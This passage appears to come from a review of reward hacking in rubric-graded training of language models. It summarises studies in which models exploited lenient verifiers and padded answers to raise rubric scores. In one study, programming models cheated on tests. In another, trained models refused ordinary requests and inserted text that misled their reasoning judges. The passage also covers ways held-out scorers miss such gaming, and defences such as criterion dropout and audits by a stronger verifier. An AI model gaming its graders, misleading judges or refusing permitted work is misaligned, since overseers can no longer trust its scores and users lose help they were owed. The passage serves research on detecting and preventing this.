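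To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training verifier had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The rise is more informative than the level, because a verifier whose verdicts vary at random also produces new credits that the panel rejects.

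Many of the mistaken credits were for partly met criteria. For example, if a criterion asked for a recommendation and the reason for it, the verifier might accept the recommendation alone. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with a different pair of judges. On the hard part of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A consistently stricter judge could explain a gap between the scores at any one time, but not why one fell while the other rose. This argument fails if the stronger judge's errors change as the model's writing changes, so Yang and colleagues also examined the outputs and found them becoming more formulaic.

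The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so the researchers used it only every 20 steps. Their remedy was to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. On science questions, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%.

A developer can also let a stronger verifier correct some of the training rewards. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested this on programming tasks, starting with a model that cheated in about a quarter of its outputs. When the verifier started with the groups that had the fewest passing outputs, cheating almost disappeared within about ten steps. When it checked groups in random order, the cheating rate remained at 36% to 52%. The correction worked only if a cheating output scored lower than an honest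 failure, because when all the passing outputs in a group are cheats, scoring them as ordinary failures leaves the group without a training signal.

### What a held-out scorer can miss

A stronger judge that uses the same rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained using the strong verifier. With the rubric, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded accuracy or avoiding something undesirable. Extra material could therefore raise the score while making the answer worse, like the filler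 claims in fact-checked answers.

The held-out scorer may also be no more accurate than the one it is checking. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement with human experts, where 100 is perfect agreement. The strong training verifier scored 80.2 for medicine and 80.1 for science, so when it disagreed with the panel, it may have been right about as often. The weak verifier scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, so the evidence against it is more convincing.

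A held-out scorer that reads only the processed output can't detect damage in the erased part either.

Outputs that mislead one model can mislead another. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with small reasoning judges and used a much larger model as the reference. The trained models refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the judges, yet the reference scores rose along with the training scores, which would normally suggest real improvement. One 8-billion-parameter model also scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark with a different judge, ahead of several much more capable models. The researchers found the problem by reading the outputs.
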